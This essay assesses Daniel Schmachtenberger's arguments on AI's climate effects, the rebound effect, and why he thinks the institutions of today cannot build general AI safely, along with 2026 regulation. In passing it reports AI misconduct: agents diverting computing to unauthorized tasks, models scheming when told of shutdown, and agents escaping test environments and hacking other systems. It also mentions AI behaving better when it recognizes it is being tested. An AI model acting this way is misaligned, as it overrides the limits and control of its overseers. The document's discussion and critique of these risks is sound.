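Schmachtenberger argues that AI can harm the environment even if nobody uses it maliciously. In their second AI episode, in July 2024, he and Hagens described AI's effects as widening circles. The innermost circle contains data centers, which use electricity, cooling water, land and metals. The next is the use of AI to make mining, drilling and other polluting industries more efficient. The widest is the growth of the whole economy, because people spend the profits of a software company or a bank on goods that take energy and materials to produce.

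Most public concern is about data centers, which Schmachtenberger considers the least of the three. The International Energy Agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that their electricity demand rose 17 percent in 2025, while total demand rose 3 percent. Demand from AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

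Schmachtenberger called data centers the fastest-growing source of energy demand in the world. That was not true in 2025, when demand from electric vehicles grew 38 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still contributed most of the growth in power demand.

Schmachtenberger is right that the innermost circle is fairly small on a global scale. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) puts AI and data centers at about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use in 2024 and roughly 0.5 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from energy. They would add perhaps 0.1°C of warming by 2100. The local effects can be much larger. He mentioned strain on the grid in Virginia, companies waiting years for a connection, and poorer residents who can no longer afford electricity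 when data centers drive up the price.

Material use is harder to measure. In its notes on the episode, the Civilization Research Institute (2024) estimated that mining for the processors used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 produced about 965,000 metric tons of waste rock. The supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI at the time had 10,000 such processors, so the estimate implies nearly 100 tons of waste rock per processor, which seems far too high. It also attributes all of the waste rock to GPT-3, although the same processors could train and run other models.

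### Rebound and backfire

The two outer circles depend heavily on the rebound effect, the extra consumption that an efficiency gain causes. If cars can travel 10 percent farther on a gallon of fuel, the same trips take about 9 percent less fuel. If cheaper driving then leads people to drive 6 percent farther, they still use 3.6 percent less fuel than before, so the rebound cancels 60 percent of the saving. If they drive 15 percent farther, they use 4.5 percent more fuel than before. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased the use of coal. Any increase in energy use counts as backfire, although Hagens said it occurs when a 10 percent efficiency gain raises energy use by more than 10 percent.

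*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for direct rebound: an efficiency gain and demand that responds to price. In a simple model, efficiency rises by a factor *g*, the price of the service falls in proportion, and demand has a constant price elasticity *η*, which means that a 1 percent price cut raises use by about *η* percent. Energy use then changes by a factor of *g* to the power *η* − 1, so efficiency backfires, meaning that total energy use rises, only if *η* is above 1. With a tenfold efficiency gain, energy use falls by about two thirds if *η* is 0.5, stays the same if *η* is 1, and rises by 58 percent if *η* is 1.2.

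In rich countries, increased use usually doesn't cancel out the energy saved by more efficient heating and driving. Steve Sorrell and colleagues concluded in a 2009 review that direct rebound, the share of expected savings lost to increased use, is probably below 30 percent in these cases. Demand for computing seems to respond much more strongly to efficiency gains. The IEA says that the energy needed for each AI task is falling at a rate without precedent in energy history, yet total use keeps rising. In *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint* (2026), Turkay, Pehlivan and colleagues project that AI's electricity use will grow roughly tenfold by 2050 in every scenario, despite large efficiency gains. Lower prices are one reason for rising use, but people also use AI more as it gets better.

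Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argued in 2025 that market incentives strongly influence how companies use efficiency gains. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which draws on their work, distinguishes direct rebound, when people use a more efficient AI system more, from indirect rebound, when they spend the time or money it saves on other things that consume resources. For example, a firm might save money on accounting and spend it on flights. *Expert Assessment* goes further and treats net environmental harm as the normal result. Economists have long disputed that, as *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) acknowledges. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that rebound across a whole economy may exceed 50 percent. That is a serious problem for climate plans that ignore rebound, but a rebound of 60 percent still leaves 40 percent of the saving.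 Schmachtenberger's claim that efficiency on its own leads to more total energy use is therefore too strong as a general rule.

Hagens supported it by saying that energy efficiency has risen 36 percent and world energy use 63 percent since 1990 (1996 in the show notes). If efficiency means output per unit of energy, output must have risen about 122 percent (1.36 × 1.63 ≈ 2.22). These figures don't show that efficiency caused the increase in energy use, because Hagens would also need to know how much output would have grown without the efficiency gains.

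If output would have risen 122 percent without the efficiency gains, energy use would have risen 122 percent too, so efficiency reduced it by about 26 percent. If output would have risen 63 percent, efficiency made no difference to energy use. Efficiency backfired, raising energy use, only if output would have risen less than that. The world's population grew by about half over the period, so output per person would have had to grow by less than a tenth in about three decades without the gains. That is possible, since cheap energy helps economies grow, but Hagens's figures cannot establish that efficiency backfired.

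Schmachtenberger's doubts about clean energy have the same gap. He noted that fossil fuel use has risen almost every year despite dams, reactors and solar panels, and asked whether the world would have been better off without them and their side effects. But without them, people would have burned more coal and gas or used less electricity. In 2025, solar power for the first time contributed more than any other source to the growth in world energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Gas came second, which supports his point that new sources do not automatically replace old ones. He suggested shutting down a megawatt of fossil fuel capacity for every new megawatt of renewables. This rule would work better if it counted energy delivered, because a megawatt of solar panels produces much less in a year than a megawatt of coal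 plant running around the clock.

### Cheaper oil and a larger economy

In the middle circle, AI can make it profitable to extract resources that companies would otherwise leave in the ground. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $70 to produce and sells for $65. Drilling would lose money, but if AI cut the production cost by 10 percent, to $63, it would be profitable. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) describes the same effect in deep-sea mining, where AI could make exploration cheaper and lead to more discoveries.

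Schmachtenberger overstated how widely the oil industry has adopted AI. He said that 92 percent of oil companies had major contracts with AI companies to improve extraction. The figure comes from EY's *Applying AI in oil and gas*, which says that 92 percent were investing in AI for any purpose or planned to within two years. Half the executives in that report said they had begun to use it. According to DeSmog's *Can AI Slash Pollution?* (2025), 44 percent of companies in IBM's May 2025 survey of 105 executives were using AI in exploration.

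Even partial adoption could matter. IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 10 to 30 billion barrels to recoverable oil in the United States. Burning all of it would release about as much carbon dioxide as the world's energy system now emits in six weeks to four months. The net increase would be smaller because some of this oil would replace oil from elsewhere.

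Holly and Will Alpine, former Microsoft employees who now campaign on the issue, worked with researchers from Purdue University and elsewhere to lead a study of the worldwide effect, modeling AI's productivity gains in both fossil fuels and renewables. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that AI could add emissions equal to 1 to 5 percent of the world energy sector's total, or 3 to 13 times that of data centers. Across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI brought no productivity gain in fossil fuels. The model leaves out breakthroughs in clean technology, such as fusion or long-duration storage.

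Researchers at the Grantham Research Institute estimated that AI could instead cut emissions by up to 5.4 billion metric tons a year, according to Scientific American, which is nearly three times the upper end of the increase the Alpines found. But that would require people to direct AI toward cleaner transport, energy and food, while the Alpines assumed that oil companies would keep using it to produce oil. The estimates differ largely because they assume different uses of AI, which fits Schmachtenberger's view that its users' purposes determine its effects.

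Schmachtenberger's list of AI's possible climate benefits is dated. He took it from "Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning", which he said in 2024 had been written the year before, but David Rolnick and colleagues circulated it in 2019, well before ChatGPT. The Civilization Research Institute notes also claim that AI cannot make scientific breakthroughs that require new theory. This is no longer a safe assumption, because AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

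Schmachtenberger has a better argument about time. Even if AI helped physicists solve fusion soon, companies would need many years to build enough power plants to replace fossil fuels. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call the emissions that build up before AI's benefits arrive a "carbon debt". Later emissions cuts might offset it, but they would not undo the damage from the extra warming in the meantime.

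Sterman and Turliuk's work also supports his view that the widest circle matters more than data centers. MIT Sloan reports that if AI eventually raises world output by 25 percent, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C, an increase three times the direct effect of AI and data centers. That increase is serious, but much slower than Hagens feared in 2023, when he wondered whether AI could bring atmospheric carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level was then about 420, so it would have to rise more than twice as fast as in any year on record.

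The Civilization Research Institute estimated that AI-driven growth would require an extra 739 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, which is about as much as all American nuclear plants generate but less than half a percent of the world's energy use. The estimate relies on the Garrett relation, which ties energy use to all the output the world economy has ever produced. The relation assumes a fixed link between wealth and energy, which is the point in dispute.

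Governments can weaken the link between growth and emissions. Sterman and Turliuk find that the world could still keep warming below 2°C while AI transforms the economy, given a substantial carbon price and other strong policies. Schmachtenberger also wants polluters to pay for the damage they cause, but he doubts that governments competing for growth will make them.

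## Why he thinks safe AI needs different institutions, and what he proposes

Schmachtenberger trusts competing governments no further with AI than with pollution. He argues that no company or state of the present kind can safely build increasingly general AI. He made this case in pieces, and out of order, near the end of his 2023 conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification. It has five steps:

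1. Markets and states together already act as a general intelligence that serves narrow goals.
2. Any finite list of measures leaves out something that matters.
3. Anyone who optimizes hard enough for the listed measures damages what the list leaves out.
4. People who build an AI pass on the goals of the organization they work for.
5. So only a group whose goal is the lasting thriving of all life could safely build increasingly general AI.

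### The market as a misaligned intelligence

Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals, so he says corporations, states and the world economy are "already a general autonomous superintelligence" that runs on people instead of processors. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which also moves the world in a direction nobody chose. Smith thought that direction was mostly good, but Schmachtenberger thinks the system is turning the living world into money.

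The economist Friedrich Hayek described in 1945 how a market can act intelligently. When a source of tin runs out, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without having to know why. But unlike a chess program, a market has no goal of its own. If a government taxes coal heavily enough, the same price system leads investors to wind farms. Companies do defend their interests, but often on opposite sides. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that nobody is pursuing the growth of the whole system and that growth results from people pursuing their own ends, which describes many agents rather than one. The superintelligence is best taken as a metaphor, and the rest of his argument works without it as long as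 the organizations that build AI have narrow goals.

Markets can also restrain a misaligned AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorized tasks. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing more valuable, which helps limit further diversion. This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that everyone shares, because that loss reduces the return to production more than it reduces the agent's reward. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible numbers, and these implied fairly low diversion "for now". The numbers are guesses, but the mechanism supports part of Schmachtenberger's view, since prices limit harm to a firm's own output better than harm to everybody.

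### What a list leaves out

Schmachtenberger said a superintelligence should not maximize economic output, since war and addiction can raise it. Even if its builders made it account for inequality, carbon and a hundred other measures, it could still destroy anything they left out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They showed that, under fairly general conditions, an AI that optimizes for only some of the things people value eventually leaves people worse off when those things compete for limited resources.

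The result depends greatly on how hard an institution optimizes what it measures. Suppose a ministry divides 100 acres between crops, which it counts, and wetland, which it doesn't, and the true value of each is the square root of its acreage. The total value is 13.4 with 20 acres of crops and peaks at 14.1 with 50. It falls to 13.4 with 80 acres and to 10 with 100, when no wetland is left. If a law protects 40 acres of wetland, the ministry can plant only 60 acres of crops, and the total is within 1 percent of the peak, even though the legislators had only a rough idea of what wetland is worth.

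An incomplete list can therefore work well if someone sets limits and can tighten them later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise found that people can avoid the harm by updating the AI's goals or by restricting its effects on things the goals leave out. Schmachtenberger can reply that nobody protects a wetland whose importance nobody has noticed. That is a good reason to keep the power to stop and correct an AI, but it does not show that the builder's goals must be perfect.

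### Who could build it

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A company with narrow goals could have good reasons to build a corrigible system, since few customers want an AI that ignores instructions. Similarly, elevator manufacturers want profits, and they install brakes that hold when a cable snaps because building codes and customers demand them.

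However, nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI reliably corrigible, and the same difficulty undermines the claim that builders pass on their goals to the AI. Developers train a system on examples and feedback, and it may learn goals they didn't intend. In *The Narrow Path*, the text of a TED talk, Harris (2025) mentions models that lied and schemed when told they would be shut down. A group devoted to all life could fail in the same way. Schmachtenberger allows for this, saying only that such a group could "possibly" succeed.

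A corrigible AI would still harm others if its owners wanted it to. Schmachtenberger's argument is stronger as a claim about how owners will use AI than as a claim about losing control of it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) defend a more careful version, arguing that an AI can obey its operators perfectly and still cause bad outcomes if their goals conflict with other people's. They conclude that researchers need to align AI and institutions together. They don't ask the builder to serve all life, but they do ask for better ways to represent what people value than a ranking of preferences.

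Probably no real group could meet Schmachtenberger's condition. A group committed to all life would still have to decide whether to exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. It would have to rank some goods above others, and by his reasoning any explicit ranking would omit something. Hagens asked whether small nonprofits could build AI in the service of life, or whether armies and corporations would outcompete them. Schmachtenberger answered that "it doesn't look good". In practice, his argument implies that nobody should build more general AI yet.

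In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more explicitly for a related worry. They say one reason institutions have served people tolerably well is that institutions depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so people can influence them by striking, emigrating or refusing to buy. If AI does the work, a government can live on revenue from AI companies, much as some already live on oil revenue, and has less reason to please its citizens. People could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Researchers can test parts of this account by tracking, for example, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. The account also implies that AI would remove an existing safeguard, whereas Schmachtenberger puts more weight on how badly institutions behaved before AI.

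*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment would shrink the market for what AI produces, and angry voters could stop the construction of data centers.

### Catastrophe or control

In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state toward which a system tends to move. Schmachtenberger sees two attractors for civilization, both bad. He called them chaos and oppression in *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a 2021 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, and gave the West's failure to regulate markets and China's digital authoritarianism as examples. By 2023 he was calling them catastrophe and dystopia.

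He used the example of a national forest to explain how the two outcomes are linked. A state can stop loggers from cutting the forest down because its police are stronger than any logging company. No authority has that power over states, so rival states keep racing until the race ends in catastrophe. A world authority strong enough to stop them could prevent this, but nobody could remove it if it became corrupt. AI would make such an authority's job easier, because software can read everyone's messages and watch every camera. Schmachtenberger thinks that with enough sensors it could also track goods and resources well enough to replace markets with central planning. In a passage on the P2P Foundation Wiki page *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, Benjamin Life adds that the obvious cure for each outcome pushes society toward the other.

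Bostrom described much the same dilemma in 2019. He argued that if some future technology let any small group destroy a city, only very intrusive surveillance might prevent it. But governments can often control a few sites instead of watching everyone. International inspectors, for example, track uranium and plutonium in most countries. The most powerful AI also depends on a handful of chipmakers and some very large data centers. This kind of control protects less as the same abilities get cheaper and spread, so the dilemma may get worse over time. Central control also doesn't guarantee against catastrophe. Soviet secrecy kept the operators at Chernobyl from learning about a dangerous flaw in their reactor.

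### The third attractor

Schmachtenberger wants a future he calls the third attractor, which would avoid both outcomes. In 2023 he described it as "some new thing" that would spread decisions among many people, as a market does, but without pushing harm onto outsiders. The notes to Green Pill's *The Metacrisis with Daniel Schmachtenberger* call it a "more antifragile world", one that grows stronger under stress. These descriptions cover what the third attractor should achieve, but not how it would work. Its more definite parts are prices that include harm, restraint by agreement, proof of safety and better collective decisions.

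His example of the problem with prices was PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. On The Great Simplification in 2024, he said the industry was worth $30 billion to $40 billion a year, while cleaning up each year's pollution would cost $16 trillion. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, cleanup would still cost at least four times the industry's sales. He concluded that the market as people know it would collapse if companies had to pay their real costs. More likely, companies would stop using PFAS in pizza boxes and ski wax and keep using them where nothing else works.

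He argued that the countries or companies at the front of a race are the ones who can end it, since an offer to stop means more from a likely winner. The United States tried something like this in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and offered to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. A leader's offer can look like an attempt to lock in its lead, so it also needs the conditions that make agreements hold, such as reliable inspection.

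### Proof of safety

Schmachtenberger would apply the precautionary principle to AI. If a technology has a real chance of causing irreversible catastrophe, its developers should have to show that it is safe before they go ahead. He said lawmakers acted on leaded gasoline only after it had caused harm, and humanity may not survive making the same mistake with AI.

In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the lead additive used in gasoline. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. After several months of study, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful. Sales resumed in 1926. Schmachtenberger is right about the burden of proof, because the committee looked for reasons to prohibit the fuel rather than evidence that it was safe. But the fuel could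 also have passed a safety test that lasted only a few months.

"Proof" also has to mean good evidence rather than certainty, because nobody can foresee every effect of an invention and a demand for certainty would block everything. Drug regulators ask for good evidence from trials, and they accept that some patients will die waiting for a useful drug. That is a reasonable model for AI, although an AI system, unlike a drug, could leave the laboratory by itself or behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

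### Deciding together

In 2021 Schmachtenberger said the third attractor had to be the people themselves, educated and equipped with better technology. He argued that democracy relied on the printing press and that anyone founding a democracy today would use computers. The best-known test of this idea is in Taiwan.

In 2015 Taiwanese officials and volunteers used software called Polis to work out rules for Uber. Participants posted short statements and voted on one another's, but could not reply, which left little room for quarrels. The software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that won support in every group, such as a demand for proper insurance. The government used the results in its regulations. In 2024 about 450 randomly chosen citizens met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes, and AI helped summarize their discussions. Within months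 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers.

These cases show that software can help strangers find common ground on a specific question. They provide little evidence about races between states. Taiwan's government could enforce what its citizens agreed on, but no assembly in Taiwan can bind China or the United States. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so it is still part of the race despite good deliberation at home.

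### Harris's narrow path

In his 2025 TED talk, Tristan Harris presented a similar choice. He said that spreading AI's power to everyone would probably lead to chaos, and that concentrating it in a few companies or states would probably lead to dystopia. He proposed a "narrow path" on which power comes with responsibility at every level.

The talk never mentions Schmachtenberger, even in its acknowledgments, but it very probably draws on him. Your Undivided Attention, which Harris co-hosts, called him a "friend and mentor" of Harris in 2021 and announced that it would reuse his ideas. The talk also uses his term "omni-use" and links wisdom to restraint, as he does. On The Great Simplification (2026), Harris said that he and Hagens had both learned much from Schmachtenberger. But the basic scheme is older than Harris's or Schmachtenberger's version of it. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the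 economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson placed liberty between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong.

Harris adds steps that a legislature could take next year. He would restrict manipulative AI companions for children, make developers liable for defective products, and protect employees who report dangers. People can vote for these measures, though he acknowledges that none of them would end the race.

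### What critics say about his method

Critics often complain that Schmachtenberger's own work offers too few such steps. They also object that he never properly defines wisdom. He comes closest when he describes it as the difference between what an optimization process recommends and what people should do. Two people who disagree about a dam could both accept that definition, but it wouldn't help them settle the disagreement. He would answer that any precise definition is another incomplete list. Following the physicist David Bohm, he says that people have to perceive the whole instead of separate parts. That may be good advice for a person, but a parliament also needs a procedure for making decisions when its members perceive the whole differently.

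Schmachtenberger prefers talks to papers, which makes his claims harder to check, and many of them, like the claim of a common cause, are too broad to test. His program is also circular, because reforming institutions on this scale requires institutions that already work well. He has been open about some of these limits. He told Hagens in 2024 that he was not an expert on the energy data, that he had "no vested interest in what is true here", and that listeners should correct him. He also said that nobody has comprehensive suggestions for AI. His own advice was sound but ordinary politics: he asked lobbyists to change sides, journalists to investigate, and citizens to press their legislators to slow the race.

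Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, tests Schmachtenberger's originality more fairly by comparing his ideas with existing research. Most of his diagnosis was already familiar to AI governance researchers. Wilberg thinks they can still learn from his view of civilization as misaligned and from his third attractor, because they work mainly on preventing catastrophe and should give equal attention to preventing oppression. Wilberg also divides Moloch into perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection, which makes the idea easier to test.

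### Laws and agreements in 2026

Schmachtenberger puts little faith in individual laws. He said most do not last, because the interests that opposed them hire more lobbyists and get them reversed. But a well-designed law can create its own supporters. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered loosening American limits on lead in gasoline, but it ended up tightening them. By then most new cars had catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins, so carmakers and drivers had their own reasons to want unleaded.

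The European Union has gone furthest toward the restraint he wants. Since August 2, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion might accept a $1.5 billion fine as a cost of doing business, but losing its European customers would hurt it more.

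Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law has a serious gap, because an AI can do harm before its developer releases it. The law also doesn't require a regulator's approval before release, so it falls short of requiring proof of safety.

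American voters acted more directly on November 3, siding against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Companies had left these problems to their neighbors, who could refuse them without a new form of democracy. But a company can build in another town, and the measures did not address what the data centers would be used to create.

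Britain hopes an international agreement will reach the countries that local votes and European law cannot. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so Britain is also waiting for others to act. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, but it had no penalties and their companies kept racing to develop AI.
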